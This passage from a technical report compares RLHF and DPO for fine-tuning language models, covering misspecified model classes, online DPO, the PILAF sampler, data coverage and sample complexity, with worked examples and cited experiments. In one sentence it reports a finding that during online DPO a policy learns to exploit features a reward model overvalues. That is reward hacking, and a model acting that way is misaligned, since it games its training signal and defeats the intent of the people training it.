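This result does not fit well with the assumption, made in the section that introduces it, that the optimal policy is log-linear. Under that assumption, $\pi_{\theta^*}=\pi^*$, the divergence is zero, and DPO has no extra term to reduce, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' proposition. But the proof in the appendix treats $\pi_{\theta^*}$ as an approximation, since a non-linear reward does not guarantee a log-linear optimal policy. A non-zero term therefore means that both the reward model class and the policy class are too small.

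In that case, lowering $\beta$ may not help, because $\pi^*$ itself depends on $\beta$. As $\beta$ falls, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the best responses and moves away from any policy that still produces worse ones. For a menu that serves the medium dish 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between the two good dishes, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ rises from 0.013 at $\beta=1$ to 0.074 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.097 at $\beta=0.01$, approaching 0.1, the expected reward lost by serving the medium dish.

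Nika and colleagues' policy class limits the size of the weights, so each of its policies gives every response some minimum probability. Unless all responses are equally good, the divergence therefore grows roughly as $1/\beta$ when $\beta$ is small, which violates the condition that it stay bounded. For DPO's extra term to vanish, the class would have to allow larger weights as $\beta$ falls, but the constant $c$ in their proof grows exponentially with the weight limit.

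Both results are also upper bounds, so a larger bound for RLHF does not prove that RLHF does worse. In the canteen with the limited formula, the closest rating gives every dish 0.5, so the mismatch is 0.5 and RLHF's extra term is 1. With $\beta=0.1$ and unlimited data, the full bound is 1.04, but the actual gap is 0.33.

Another weakness of the proof for RLHF is that it reuses a result for realizable rewards, in which the learned reward approaches the truth as data accumulate. With a limited class, the learned reward approaches the best fit to the comparisons, which may be far from the reward in the class closest to the truth. Suppose three dishes have spiciness 0, 0.1 and 1, customers value them at 0.1, 0 and 1, and the formula multiplies spiciness by a number between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 1 rates every dish within 0.1 of its true value, so RLHF's extra term should be at most 0.2. But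 if customers compare only the first two dishes, the best fit is a multiplier of zero. RLHF then returns the reference policy, which serves each dish equally often and has a gap of 0.63, while the bound at $\beta=0.1$ with unlimited data would be 0.31. The theorem does not exclude comparisons as badly chosen as these.

### When the case arises in practice

If the policy class contains the optimal policy, developers can always build a reward class that contains the true reward by using the policy network's log-ratios as scores. In that case, the reward class is too small only because of how they chose to set up the reward model, such as making it smaller than the policy, freezing most of its layers or withholding some of its input.

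A missing input can hurt performance even when the network is capable. In the earlier example of soup and salad, suppose the kitchen can now change its menu with the weather, but the manager's ratings don't depend on the weather. The ratings then predict the average preference for soup, 64.5%, every day. With $\beta=1$, RLHF serves soup at that rate in all weather and gets a regularised value of 1.59, the same as DPO did with a fixed menu. DPO now matches customers' preferences on both cold and hot days and gets 2.21. A reward model would have the same problem if it received only the last message of a conversation while the policy received all of it.

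A small reward model may still be able to represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues argue that when the policy and reward model classes are the same size, the policy class is more likely to be the limiting one, because a policy has to build the reward into its choice of each token. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, a reward model chose the best of several summaries written by the policy. Reward models much smaller than the policy did this almost as well as ones of the same size, and larger ones brought no clear improvement. However, choosing the best summary only requires ranking the summaries correctly, while RLHF also depends on how much their rewards differ.

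Shi and colleagues tested this case with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model. They used an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. To restrict the learned reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer, while they trained every layer of the policy. DPO outperformed RLHF, as the proposition predicts. However, they used online DPO, which trained on newly generated responses labelled with exact preference probabilities from the true reward, while the reward model learned from a fixed dataset. DPO's better training signal may explain part of the gap.

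## When both classes are too small

When the reward class does not contain the true reward and the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, the two methods still return the same policy under exact optimisation if the reward class equals DPO's implicit reward class. If the two reward classes differ, neither method is better in general. Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF performs better in some environments and DPO in others, both when the implicit reward class strictly contains the reward class (Proposition 8) and when the reward class strictly contains the implicit one (Proposition 9).

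### Which learned reward leads to the better policy

Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the regularised value calculated with a reward $r$ in place of the true one. RLHF's second stage maximises this quantity for the learned reward. DPO has no second stage, but its policy is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward. Therefore

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_{r_{\text{RLHF}}}(\pi),\qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_{r_{\text{DPO}}}(\pi).$$

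Both methods choose from the same policies by the same rule and differ only in the reward they learn. Shi and colleagues conclude that the better method is the one whose learned reward is better for choosing policies.

They also bound the value that a wrong reward can cost. Let $\delta$ be the largest error that a learned reward $r$ makes in the difference between two responses to the same prompt, and let $\pi_r$ be the policy in $\Pi$ that is best for $r$. For any other policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$,

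$$V(\pi)-V(\pi_r)=\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_r)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*-r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*-r]\;\le\;\delta.$$

The bracket cannot be positive, because $\pi_r$ is the best policy for $r$. The other two terms are averages of the same error under different policies, so they differ by at most $\delta$. Therefore, if a method learns every reward difference to within 0.1, its policy scores at most 0.1 below the best policy in the class.

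The bound cannot rank the methods, because the reward with the smaller $\delta$ may lead to the worse policy. In the canteen where the hot and mild dishes are worth 1 and the medium dish is worth 0, rating hot 1, mild $-1$ and medium 0 led to a better menu than rating all three equally, with a value of 0.890 against 0.667 at $\beta=0.1$. Yet the first rating has the larger $\delta$, at 2 against 1, because it underrates the mild dish by 2.

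### The four possible outcomes

If DPO's implicit reward class contains RLHF's reward class, DPO predicts the comparisons at least as well as RLHF because it fits its reward in the larger class. The reverse holds if RLHF's class contains DPO's. However, the method that predicts the comparisons better does not always perform better overall.

The table gives an example of each outcome in the canteen. The reference menu serves each dish a third of the time, both responses in each comparison come from that menu, and $\beta=0.1$. The values are calculated from the formula for $V$ and do not come from the paper. Ratings are in the order hot, mild, medium.

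| Larger class | Ratings available to RLHF | Menus available to both methods | $V$ of RLHF | $V$ of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Multiples of spiciness | Every menu except the optimal one | 0.667 | 0.959, as a limit |
| Implicit reward | Only (0.1, −0.1, 0) | Menus that follow spiciness | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Reward | Multiples of spiciness, and (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Menus that follow spiciness | 0.887 | 0.667 |
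| Reward | (1, −1, 0), (2, −2, 0) and (2, 2, 0) | The two menus that are optimal for the first two ratings | 0.890139 | 0.890143 |

In the first row, RLHF with the spiciness formula again rates every dish equally, while DPO can get arbitrarily close to the optimal menu. Shi and colleagues likewise remove a single point from a policy class in one of their constructions. Removing the point meets the requirement that the class exclude the optimal policy, but the DPO loss then has no minimum. Any menu can be improved by moving it slightly closer to the missing one, so "the policy that DPO returns" is not strictly defined.

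Removing a small region instead of a point repairs the example. Suppose the kitchen cannot offer any menu whose implicit rewards for the hot and mild dishes, relative to the medium one, lie within a distance of 0.1 from the true values. The DPO loss then has a minimum on the edge of the missing region, where $\delta$ is at most 0.14. Because DPO's policy is optimal for its implicit reward among all policies, a sharper bound applies:

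$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{DPO}}\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\le\;\frac{\delta^2}{8\beta}.$$

The inequality follows from Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about averages of exponentials of a bounded quantity. Here the inequality limits DPO's loss to 0.025, so DPO still reaches at least 0.93 and performs much better than two-stage RLHF.

RLHF's advantage in the second row depends partly on luck. The reward class contains only one function, so RLHF learns nothing from the comparisons. That function happens to favour the hot dish, and the resulting menu serves hot 67% of the time, medium 24% and mild 9%. DPO can choose any menu that follows spiciness, including this one, but it returns the reference menu because that predicts customers' choices best. RLHF's advantage also depends on a weak KL penalty, because the same RLHF menu would score below the reference menu if $\beta$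 were above about a third.

Restricting a model can help if the restriction happens to exclude its worst mistakes, and a reward class with a single function is an extreme case of this. But the manager could not have learned from the comparisons that this rating would lead to a better menu than a constant one. With a class containing only (−0.1, −0.1, 0), RLHF would have produced a worse menu than the reference if the kitchen could serve freely.

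The third row resembles the case in which only the policy class is too small. The extra rating gives the good dishes only half their true lead, so the reward class still does not contain the truth. But this rating predicts the comparisons better than any multiple of spiciness, so RLHF learns it and settles on one of the two good dishes, reaching almost the best value that any available menu can give, 0.890. By the first bound, RLHF wins here with any learned reward whose differences are within 0.22 of the true ones.

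The two examples in which the larger class wins are therefore robust to moderate changes in the classes. The lucky rating in the second row is much more contrived, and the gap in the fourth row is too small to notice in practice.

### When a richer reward class hurts RLHF

Both menus in the fourth row serve the hot dish more than 99.99% of the time. Their implicit rewards are (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0), and DPO chooses the first menu because its implicit rewards fit the comparisons less badly. RLHF would also choose the first menu without the extra rating. With the rating, it learns the rewards (2, 2, 0), which order the dishes correctly but double the true differences. RLHF then chooses the second menu, whose KL penalty is too large for the true rewards to justify.

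The size of the loss follows from the formula for $V$. For a menu that serves the hot, mild and medium dishes in proportion to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, with $t$ large,

$$V(\pi_t)\approx 1-\beta\log3+e^{-t}\,(\beta t+\beta-1).$$

The first menu has $t=1/\beta=10$, so its last term is $\beta e^{-1/\beta}$, or about $4.5\times10^{-6}$. The second has $t=20$, and its last term is about two billionths. So RLHF loses only about 4.5 millionths by using the richer reward class, because overrating the good dishes does almost no harm once a policy avoids the bad one.

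This is enough to prove that a richer reward class can hurt, because the proposition only requires a positive gap. But the harm is not always tiny. Suppose instead that the kitchen can offer only the reference menu or one that serves hot and mild equally and almost never serves medium. Let the second menu's implicit rewards be (2.1, 2.1, 0). If the only ratings available are these and a constant one, both methods choose the second menu and reach 0.959.

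Now add the rating (0.1, 0.1, 0). It still understates the good dishes badly, but it is the best of the three at predicting customers' choices:

| Rating | Predicted chance that a good dish beats medium | KL divergence from the true 73% |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 50% | 0.111 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 52% | 0.089 |
| (2.1, 2.1, 0) | 89% | 0.098 |

RLHF learns the new rating. Under this rating, switching from the reference menu would raise the expected reward by only 0.033 but add a KL penalty of 0.041, so RLHF keeps the reference menu. Adding a reward function that fits the data better therefore lowers RLHF's true value from 0.959 to 0.667. DPO is unaffected because its classes have not changed.

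Much of this harm comes from having only two menus. If the kitchen could serve the dishes in any proportions, the same rating would lead to a value of 0.837. Language models can usually change their behaviour by small amounts, so a large loss of exactly this kind seems unlikely. But the example shows that we can't guarantee in general that the loss is small.

### Why better prediction can give a worse policy

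In the two-menu example, RLHF's reward ranks every pair correctly but still leads to the wrong choice, because the differences are too small to outweigh the KL penalty. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that small differences can also slow training. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still give almost identical scores to everything the starting policy tends to produce, so the reward has little variance. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy using the rewards of its own samples, can then take arbitrarily long to improve it. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy efficiently and others do not.

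Exact optimisation fixes slow training but not wrong magnitudes. Unlike accuracy, likelihood depends on magnitudes, but it weights errors differently from $V$. In the last example, moving a predicted preference from 50% to 52% improved the fit without making the better menu worth choosing. The soup and salad example showed the opposite problem, because even large differences in reward barely change the likelihood when preferences are nearly unanimous.

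Prediction and value do agree under the conditions that made DPO's fit match the natural-gradient step: true and learned reward differences that are small compared with both 1 and $\beta$, and pairs drawn from the reference policy. Let $r_\pi$ be the implicit reward of a policy $\pi$. For a single prompt, expanding the value and the DPO loss around the reference policy gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*-r_\pi),\qquad \text{excess loss}\approx\frac14\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*-r_\pi).$$

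Both quantities are multiples of the same variance, so the policy that predicts best also has the highest value, up to the error of the approximation. DPO then returns nearly the best policy in $\Pi$, and RLHF can at most match it. RLHF does match it if both classes are linear and the reward class contains the implicit reward class, because projecting the truth onto the larger class and then onto the smaller one gives the same result as projecting it directly onto the smaller one.

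RLHF can gain a large advantage only when this approximation fails. In the canteen, a reward difference of 1 is ten times $\beta$, and the value of a menu depends strongly on effects that the expansion leaves out.

Changing how often each pair of responses is compared can also reverse the ranking, even if the model classes and people's preferences stay the same. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues with rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and $\beta=1$, DPO had a regularised value of 1.11 with equal counts and 0.84 when most comparisons involved the first and third responses. Suppose the reward model can express only a constant, so that RLHF always returns the reference policy, which has a value of 1.00. DPO then performs better with equal counts, but RLHF performs better with the unequal counts because DPO's fit makes the policy worse than the reference.

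### Classes that overlap only in part

The propositions do not cover classes that only partly overlap. Partial overlap is probably the usual case for neural networks, since a reward model and a policy may each represent some rewards that the other cannot.

In the two-token example, the two models are similar, but the only reward both can represent is a constant one. The reward model can only raise or lower A1 relative to the other three responses, while the policy can make A1 more likely only by making A2 less likely.

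Either method can perform better with these classes. With the original true reward, which only the reward model can express, RLHF had a value of 0.347 and DPO had 0.342. If the true rewards are instead $\log1.5$ for A1, $\log0.5$ for A2 and zero for B1 and B2, they are the implicit rewards of the policy that follows A with 1 three-quarters of the time, so DPO finds the optimal policy, whose value is 0.

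The reward model cannot lower A2's reward, so it has to fit all three comparisons with one weight. Labellers prefer A1 to A2 75% of the time and to each of the other two responses 60% of the time. The best fit predicts the average of these three rates, 65%. RLHF then follows A with 1 only 65% of the time and has a value of −0.012. The reference policy's value is −0.072, so RLHF still achieves most of the possible improvement.

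Each of these true rewards lies inside one of the two classes. A small enough change can move it outside both without changing which method does better, because the value each method achieves changes only slightly. So when the classes overlap, RLHF does better for some true rewards that neither model can express, and DPO does better for others. Developers cannot tell which kind of reward they face just from knowing that the networks have the same number of weights, or even that they use the same features.

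## Sampling new comparisons from the current policy

In every case so far, DPO trained on a fixed set of comparisons, usually between responses from the reference policy. Training makes some of these responses rare, but the DPO loss still gives errors on them the same weight. Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with new comparisons between the current policy's responses.

### How online DPO works

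At each step, the current policy generates two responses to every prompt in a batch, and a labeller marks the better one. A gradient step on the usual DPO loss for these pairs updates the policy, and the updated policy generates the next batch of responses. The gradient treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it ignores how changing the weights would change later batches. Iterative DPO works the same way but collects a large batch of pairs between rounds of training.

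The reference policy in the loss stays the same throughout. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, warn against replacing it with the latest policy after each round. If every round reached its optimum, $K$ rounds would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{Kr/\beta}$. That is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $K$, so with enough rounds the policy would give only its highest-reward response.

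The theory below assumes that the labels follow the true preference probabilities, as if people judged every new pair. In practice, a reward model often labels the pairs, which considerably changes the comparison with RLHF.

### Squared error on the policy's own responses

Sampling from the current policy brings DPO closer to maximising the regularised value $V$. For a single prompt, $V$ is the average of $r^*-\hat r_\theta$ over the policy's responses, because the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ already contains the KL penalty. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference in reward between two responses $y$ and $y'$. Differentiating $V$ and averaging over both orders of the pair gives

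$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r_\theta\big)\Big].$$

The gradient of $\hat r_\theta$ is $\beta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so the right-hand side is also the gradient of a squared error:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta)=-\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\bar\pi}\Big[\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r_\theta\big)^2\Big],$$

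where $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. Improving $V$ is therefore equivalent, in gradient, to a least-squares fit on the policy's own responses, as Shi and colleagues also found for explicit reward models. The equivalence holds one step at a time, since each step changes the policy that supplies the responses.

Offline DPO, like ordinary reward modelling, fits preference probabilities on a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO therefore has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward. Online DPO trains on the policy's own responses but still fits preference probabilities.

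### The PILAF sampler

In the gradient of online DPO, the error on a pair is $\sigma(\Delta r^*)-\sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta)$. When the two differences are close, this is approximately

$$\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)\,\big(\Delta r^*-\Delta\hat r_\theta\big).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 when the implicit rewards are equal but only 0.045 when they differ by 3. Online DPO therefore gives too little weight to pairs that the policy already separates clearly.

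*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) corrects this by showing labellers such pairs more often. It samples a pair with probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')/\sigma'(\Delta\hat r_\theta)$, which cancels the slope. To do this, it chooses at random between two procedures. The first draws both responses from the current policy. The second draws one response from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$, which exaggerates the changes from training, and the other from a policy proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$, which partly reverses them.

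Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B, using a reward model in place of human labellers. They report that it reached higher rewards at a lower KL divergence than the other samplers they tried, and that it cut the labelling and computation needed for iterative DPO by over 40%.

The correction relies on the sigmoid being nearly straight between the true and implicit reward differences. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and every implicit reward difference is within $\delta$ of the true one. Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that online DPO with PILAF then follows the gradient of $V$, except that the weight of each pair's squared error is off by a relative error of at most

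$$\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\;\sigma'(R_{\max}+\delta)}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, the bound is 32% for $R_{\max}=1$ but 443% for $R_{\max}=4$, which is too large to guarantee anything. A poor fit raises the bound by increasing the numerator and lowering the slope in the denominator. If the policy class excludes the optimal policy, $\delta$ can stay large however long training lasts. In small language-model experiments by the same researchers, online DPO also fell further behind RLHF as they scaled up the rewards.

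### When only the policy class is too small

Shi and colleagues use large rewards to show that online DPO may fail to close the gap with RLHF (Proposition 4). They reuse the policy class from the tied-reward example, which multiplies the uniform reference probabilities by $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1, but now limit $t$ to between −2 and 2. The true rewards are 12, 12 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Given these rewards, RLHF moves $t$ to one end of the range, where the policy mostly produces one of the two good responses. Offline DPO and online DPO with PILAF both stay at $t=0$.

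They established this by computing the gradients numerically over the whole range, but it also follows from a short calculation. Since labellers almost always prefer a good response to the bad one, the PILAF update to $t$ is nearly a positive multiple of $\sinh t-\sinh 2t$. This has the opposite sign to $t$, so online DPO returns to the uniform policy from any starting point.

The policy gets stuck because the sigmoid flattens out. Near the uniform policy, a straight-line approximation to the sigmoid turns a reward error of 12 into a probability error of 3, but the actual error is only 0.5 because the policy predicts 50% and the truth is almost 100%. Online DPO therefore acts as if the good responses had a reward of 2. As in the original example, leaving the uniform policy raises $V$ only if this reward exceeds $3\beta$, which is 3 here.

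The failure depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the rewards and $\beta$ by ten divides every value of $V$ by ten and leaves the best policy unchanged, but labellers now prefer a good response to the bad one only 77% of the time. The apparent reward becomes 1.07, well above the new threshold of 0.3. A small imbalance in the sampled pairs then moves online DPO away from the uniform policy, and it ends at the same policy as RLHF. In the original canteen example, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and $\beta=0.1$, online DPO would likewise raise the value from 0.667 to 0.890. The proposition proves that fresh comparisons can fail to help, but with noisier labels they may let online DPO match RLHF.

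### When the two classes are equal and wrong

If the reward class equals the implicit reward class, RLHF and offline DPO return the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both (Proposition 7). Shi and colleagues keep the policy class but change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0. They again compute the gradients numerically, this time drawing both responses from the current policy. The table gives the regularised values of the resulting policies in both examples, calculated from the formula for $V$ with $\beta=1$.

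| Policy | Rewards 12, 12, 0 (policy class too small) | Rewards 24, 12, 0 (classes equal and wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 8.00 | 12.00 |
| Offline DPO | 8.00 | 15.60 |
| Two-stage RLHF | 9.93 | 15.60 |
| Online DPO | 8.00 | 20.34 |
| Best available policy | 9.93 | 20.34 |

In the second example, the policy should favour the first response as strongly as it can. Offline DPO stops at $t=0.76$ because its fixed dataset still includes comparisons of the second response with the third, and fitting those comparisons requires a lower $t$. Online DPO samples fewer of them as the second response becomes rare. Its update stays positive over the whole range, so it reaches $t=2$.

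This comparison favours online DPO because it receives new preference labels throughout training, while RLHF relies on a reward model fitted once. With a finite dataset, the new labels would add information about what people want. With unlimited comparisons, the original dataset already contains every preference probability, but after the first stage RLHF uses only its reward model, which is a compromise suited to the reference policy's responses.

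RLHF can catch up with online DPO if, after each round, people label pairs from the latest policy and developers refit the reward model to these new comparisons alone. In the second example, RLHF's value is 15.60 after the first round, 19.49 after the second and 20.34 after the third, the same as online DPO. The advantage in Proposition 7 therefore comes from the new comparisons, not from doing without a reward model.

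Sampling new comparisons can also help when only the reward class is too small. In the canteen where ratings must be multiples of spiciness, RLHF achieved a value of 0.667 with a fixed rating formula. If the manager refits the formula to choices from the current menu, a slight initial imbalance between the hot and mild dishes grows over several rounds, and RLHF reaches 0.890, still below DPO's 0.959.

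If a fixed reward model labels the online pairs, online DPO learns that model's preferences instead of people's, which makes it another way of carrying out RLHF's second stage. In the second example, if the labels come from the reward model that RLHF fitted to the original data, online DPO can match them perfectly at $t=0.76$. It therefore stops there, with a value of 15.60, and loses its advantage. In the first example, the reward model is already correct, so using it as the labeller changes nothing and online DPO remains stuck.

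### What the comparisons have to cover

The examples above have only three responses, all of which the reference policy produces often. Real datasets leave out almost every possible response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study this problem through coverage, which measures how much more likely a trained policy can make a response than the policy that generated the data. Global coverage requires

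$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could return. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

The DPO loss does not stop probability from moving to responses outside the data, as in the earlier example with a response that was never compared. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the implicit rewards are nearly correct on the data. Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good responses a probability of 50% each and never produces a third. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that gives the first two about 18% each has implicit rewards within about 0.1 of the truth, but it gives the third response the remaining 63% or so, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

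RLHF's second stage applies the KL penalty to new responses sampled from the policy, which don't need labels. Any probability on the third response would make the penalty infinite, so no finite reward could offset it. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$, and local coverage is enough for a performance guarantee.

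The difference is smaller in practice than in the proofs. Language models give every response some probability, so global coverage formally holds, but with an extremely large $C$. RLHF's guarantee can also be weak. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it covers policies up to a KL divergence of 20, and these policies can still make some responses vastly more likely than before. The guarantee also fails if the reward model can give unlimited scores.

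Song and colleagues tested the role of unlabelled samples with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds a KL penalty to DPO and measures it on the current policy's responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for DPO. It also reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was below published results for PPO.

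Each round of new labels can also improve the coverage of the next. Kim and colleagues analyse log-linear policies, assuming that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that labels follow the true preferences. In the worst case, any method that labels only the reference policy's responses needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to learn the optimal policy's weights to within an error $\varepsilon$. Online DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the size of the weights and $C$ measures coverage of the response features. The first batch must be large enough to overcome the poor initial coverage, but it moves the policy closer to the optimum, where further comparisons are more informative.

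This lower bound also applies to RLHF with a fixed reward model, so the result supports collecting new labels rather than using DPO. New labels help only with responses that the policy produces, a limit that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) stresses for online preference methods. If a policy almost never writes a good answer, labellers will rarely see one to choose.

### Experiments on online and offline training

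Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison at Google DeepMind, reported in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the truth and used it to relabel four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online method first trained a preference model, the same size as the policy, on the same labels, then used it to judge the policy's new responses. Both methods trained the policy with the IPO loss, so the online method's pairs came from a different source, but it used no additional labels from the true preference model.

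The online method generally won more comparisons than the offline method at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues then shuffled all the pairs from the online run and trained an offline policy on them. This policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online one, but it did little better than the ordinary offline policy on most datasets. They concluded that data coverage alone could not explain the gap.

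Their test concerns the variety of responses in the dataset, so it does not contradict the coverage theorems. The order may matter because the policy class is limited. In the example with rewards of 24, 12 and 0, fitting the comparisons from all three rounds of refreshed RLHF at once gives a policy with a value of 17.97, compared with 20.34 for training on the rounds in order, because the early pairs still pull the policy towards a compromise. If this explanation is right, order should matter less for larger policies. With policies up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data did shrink on two of the three datasets tested, although the gap between online and ordinary offline training closed much more slowly.

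Offline policies classified 60–70% of the dataset's preference pairs correctly, while online policies stayed around 50% but wrote better responses. Training offline on pairs from the final online policy barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, which makes the data closer to on-policy at the start of training.

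These experiments used small T5 models that are now dated, but later work found a similar gap. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared offline and iterative DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They labelled the iterative pairs with a reward model trained on the offline data. Iterative DPO had an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for offline DPO, but took almost three times as long to train. Training offline on the original pairs, with the reward model's probabilities as additional targets, raised the win rate to 68.0%, so about half of the gain required no new responses.

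Iterative DPO's advantage depended on the quality of the labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the original preferences, it still led offline DPO by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, while offline DPO scored 37.6%. The reward model had learned very little from such noisy data, and each round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.

*CroCo* (2026) found that online DPO did worse than offline DPO even with an established external reward model. Offline DPO on pairs that the reward model had labelled in advance improved on the baseline by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. The paper attributes the gap to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit features that the reward model overvalues.

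*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared offline DPO with RLHF on a public dataset of human preferences. DPO kept getting better at predicting preferences on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell. RLHF's win rate rose throughout the tested range. At small KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same divergence, the opposite of what Tang and colleagues found for online training. *Ultra-DPO* suggests that DPO benefits from learning directly from human labels while the policy still resembles the one that produced the data, and that once the policy has moved further away, feedback on its current responses becomes more useful, even from an imperfect reward model.

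## How many comparisons each method needs

Most of the results so far assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite dataset, a method learns a slightly wrong reward even if its model class contains the truth, because the noisy judgements cannot determine a preference probability exactly. The size of the error depends on how many numbers the method has to estimate. RLHF estimates a reward and DPO estimates a policy, so RLHF may need fewer comparisons if the reward is simpler than its optimal policy.

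### Bounds for linear rewards and log-linear policies

Nika and colleagues compare the methods when both classes contain the truth. Their linear reward model has $d_R$ features with a weight vector $\omega$, and their log-linear policy has $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons and an exact solution to every training problem, the unregularised gaps are

$$G(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=D(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})+\tilde\Theta\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right),\qquad G(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=D(\pi_{\text{DPO}})+\Theta\!\left(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\right).$$

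As before, $D$ is the part of the gap that comes from the KL penalty. $\Theta$ gives the order of the remaining error, ignoring constant factors, and the tilde means it also ignores logarithmic factors.

Quadrupling the number of features doubles the RLHF error term and quadruples the DPO term. RLHF therefore has the smaller term on small datasets if the reward and the policy need the same number of features, and the gap widens if the reward needs fewer. Nika and colleagues expect a large difference in the number of features in problems where each action changes the situation the policy faces next, and they extend their bounds to a simple class of such problems.

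More data favours DPO. Four times as many comparisons halve the RLHF term but divide the DPO term by four. Ignoring constants, DPO has the smaller term once

$$n>\frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2 d_R}.$$

With 1,000 dimensions for both models and $\beta=0.1$, this happens at 100,000 comparisons. If the reward has only 100 dimensions, it happens at a million.

Nika and colleagues add that language models usually have more dimensions than there are comparisons, and conclude that RLHF has the smaller gap in that case. The bounds do not support this conclusion, because in that case they rule out no possible gap for either method. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, but both terms exceed 1 when $n$ is smaller than the dimension.

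The DPO bound also holds only above a minimum dataset size, which is proportional to the trace of the inverse covariance matrix of the policy features. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, comparisons that cover all $d_P$ directions can vary only a little in each. The trace is therefore at least $d_P^2/4$, which is 250,000 when $d_P = 1{,}000$.

The formulas also leave out constants that can be large. RLHF's error includes a factor of $1/\sigma'(2F)$, where $F$ is the maximum length of the weight vector $\omega$. This factor is 9.5 for $F=1$ and 405 for $F=3$. It grows because the size of a reward difference is hard to estimate from nearly unanimous choices, as in the soup and salad example.

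### Why DPO looks better on large datasets

DPO's faster improvement with $n$ comes from how Nika and colleagues bound the errors. If all learned reward differences are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in regularised value. If the policy is also optimal for the learned reward among all policies, it loses at most $\varepsilon^2/(8\beta)$, which is the smaller bound when $\varepsilon$ is below $8\beta$.

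With even coverage of the features, $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so the linear bound shrinks at the same rate and the squared bound shrinks as $1/n$. Both bounds apply to both methods in the setting of Nika and colleagues, where the policy features can express any available reward, although they use a linear bound for RLHF and a squared one for DPO. With the squared bound, RLHF's loss in regularised value on large datasets is of order $d_R/(\beta n)$, the same as DPO's except for the dimension.

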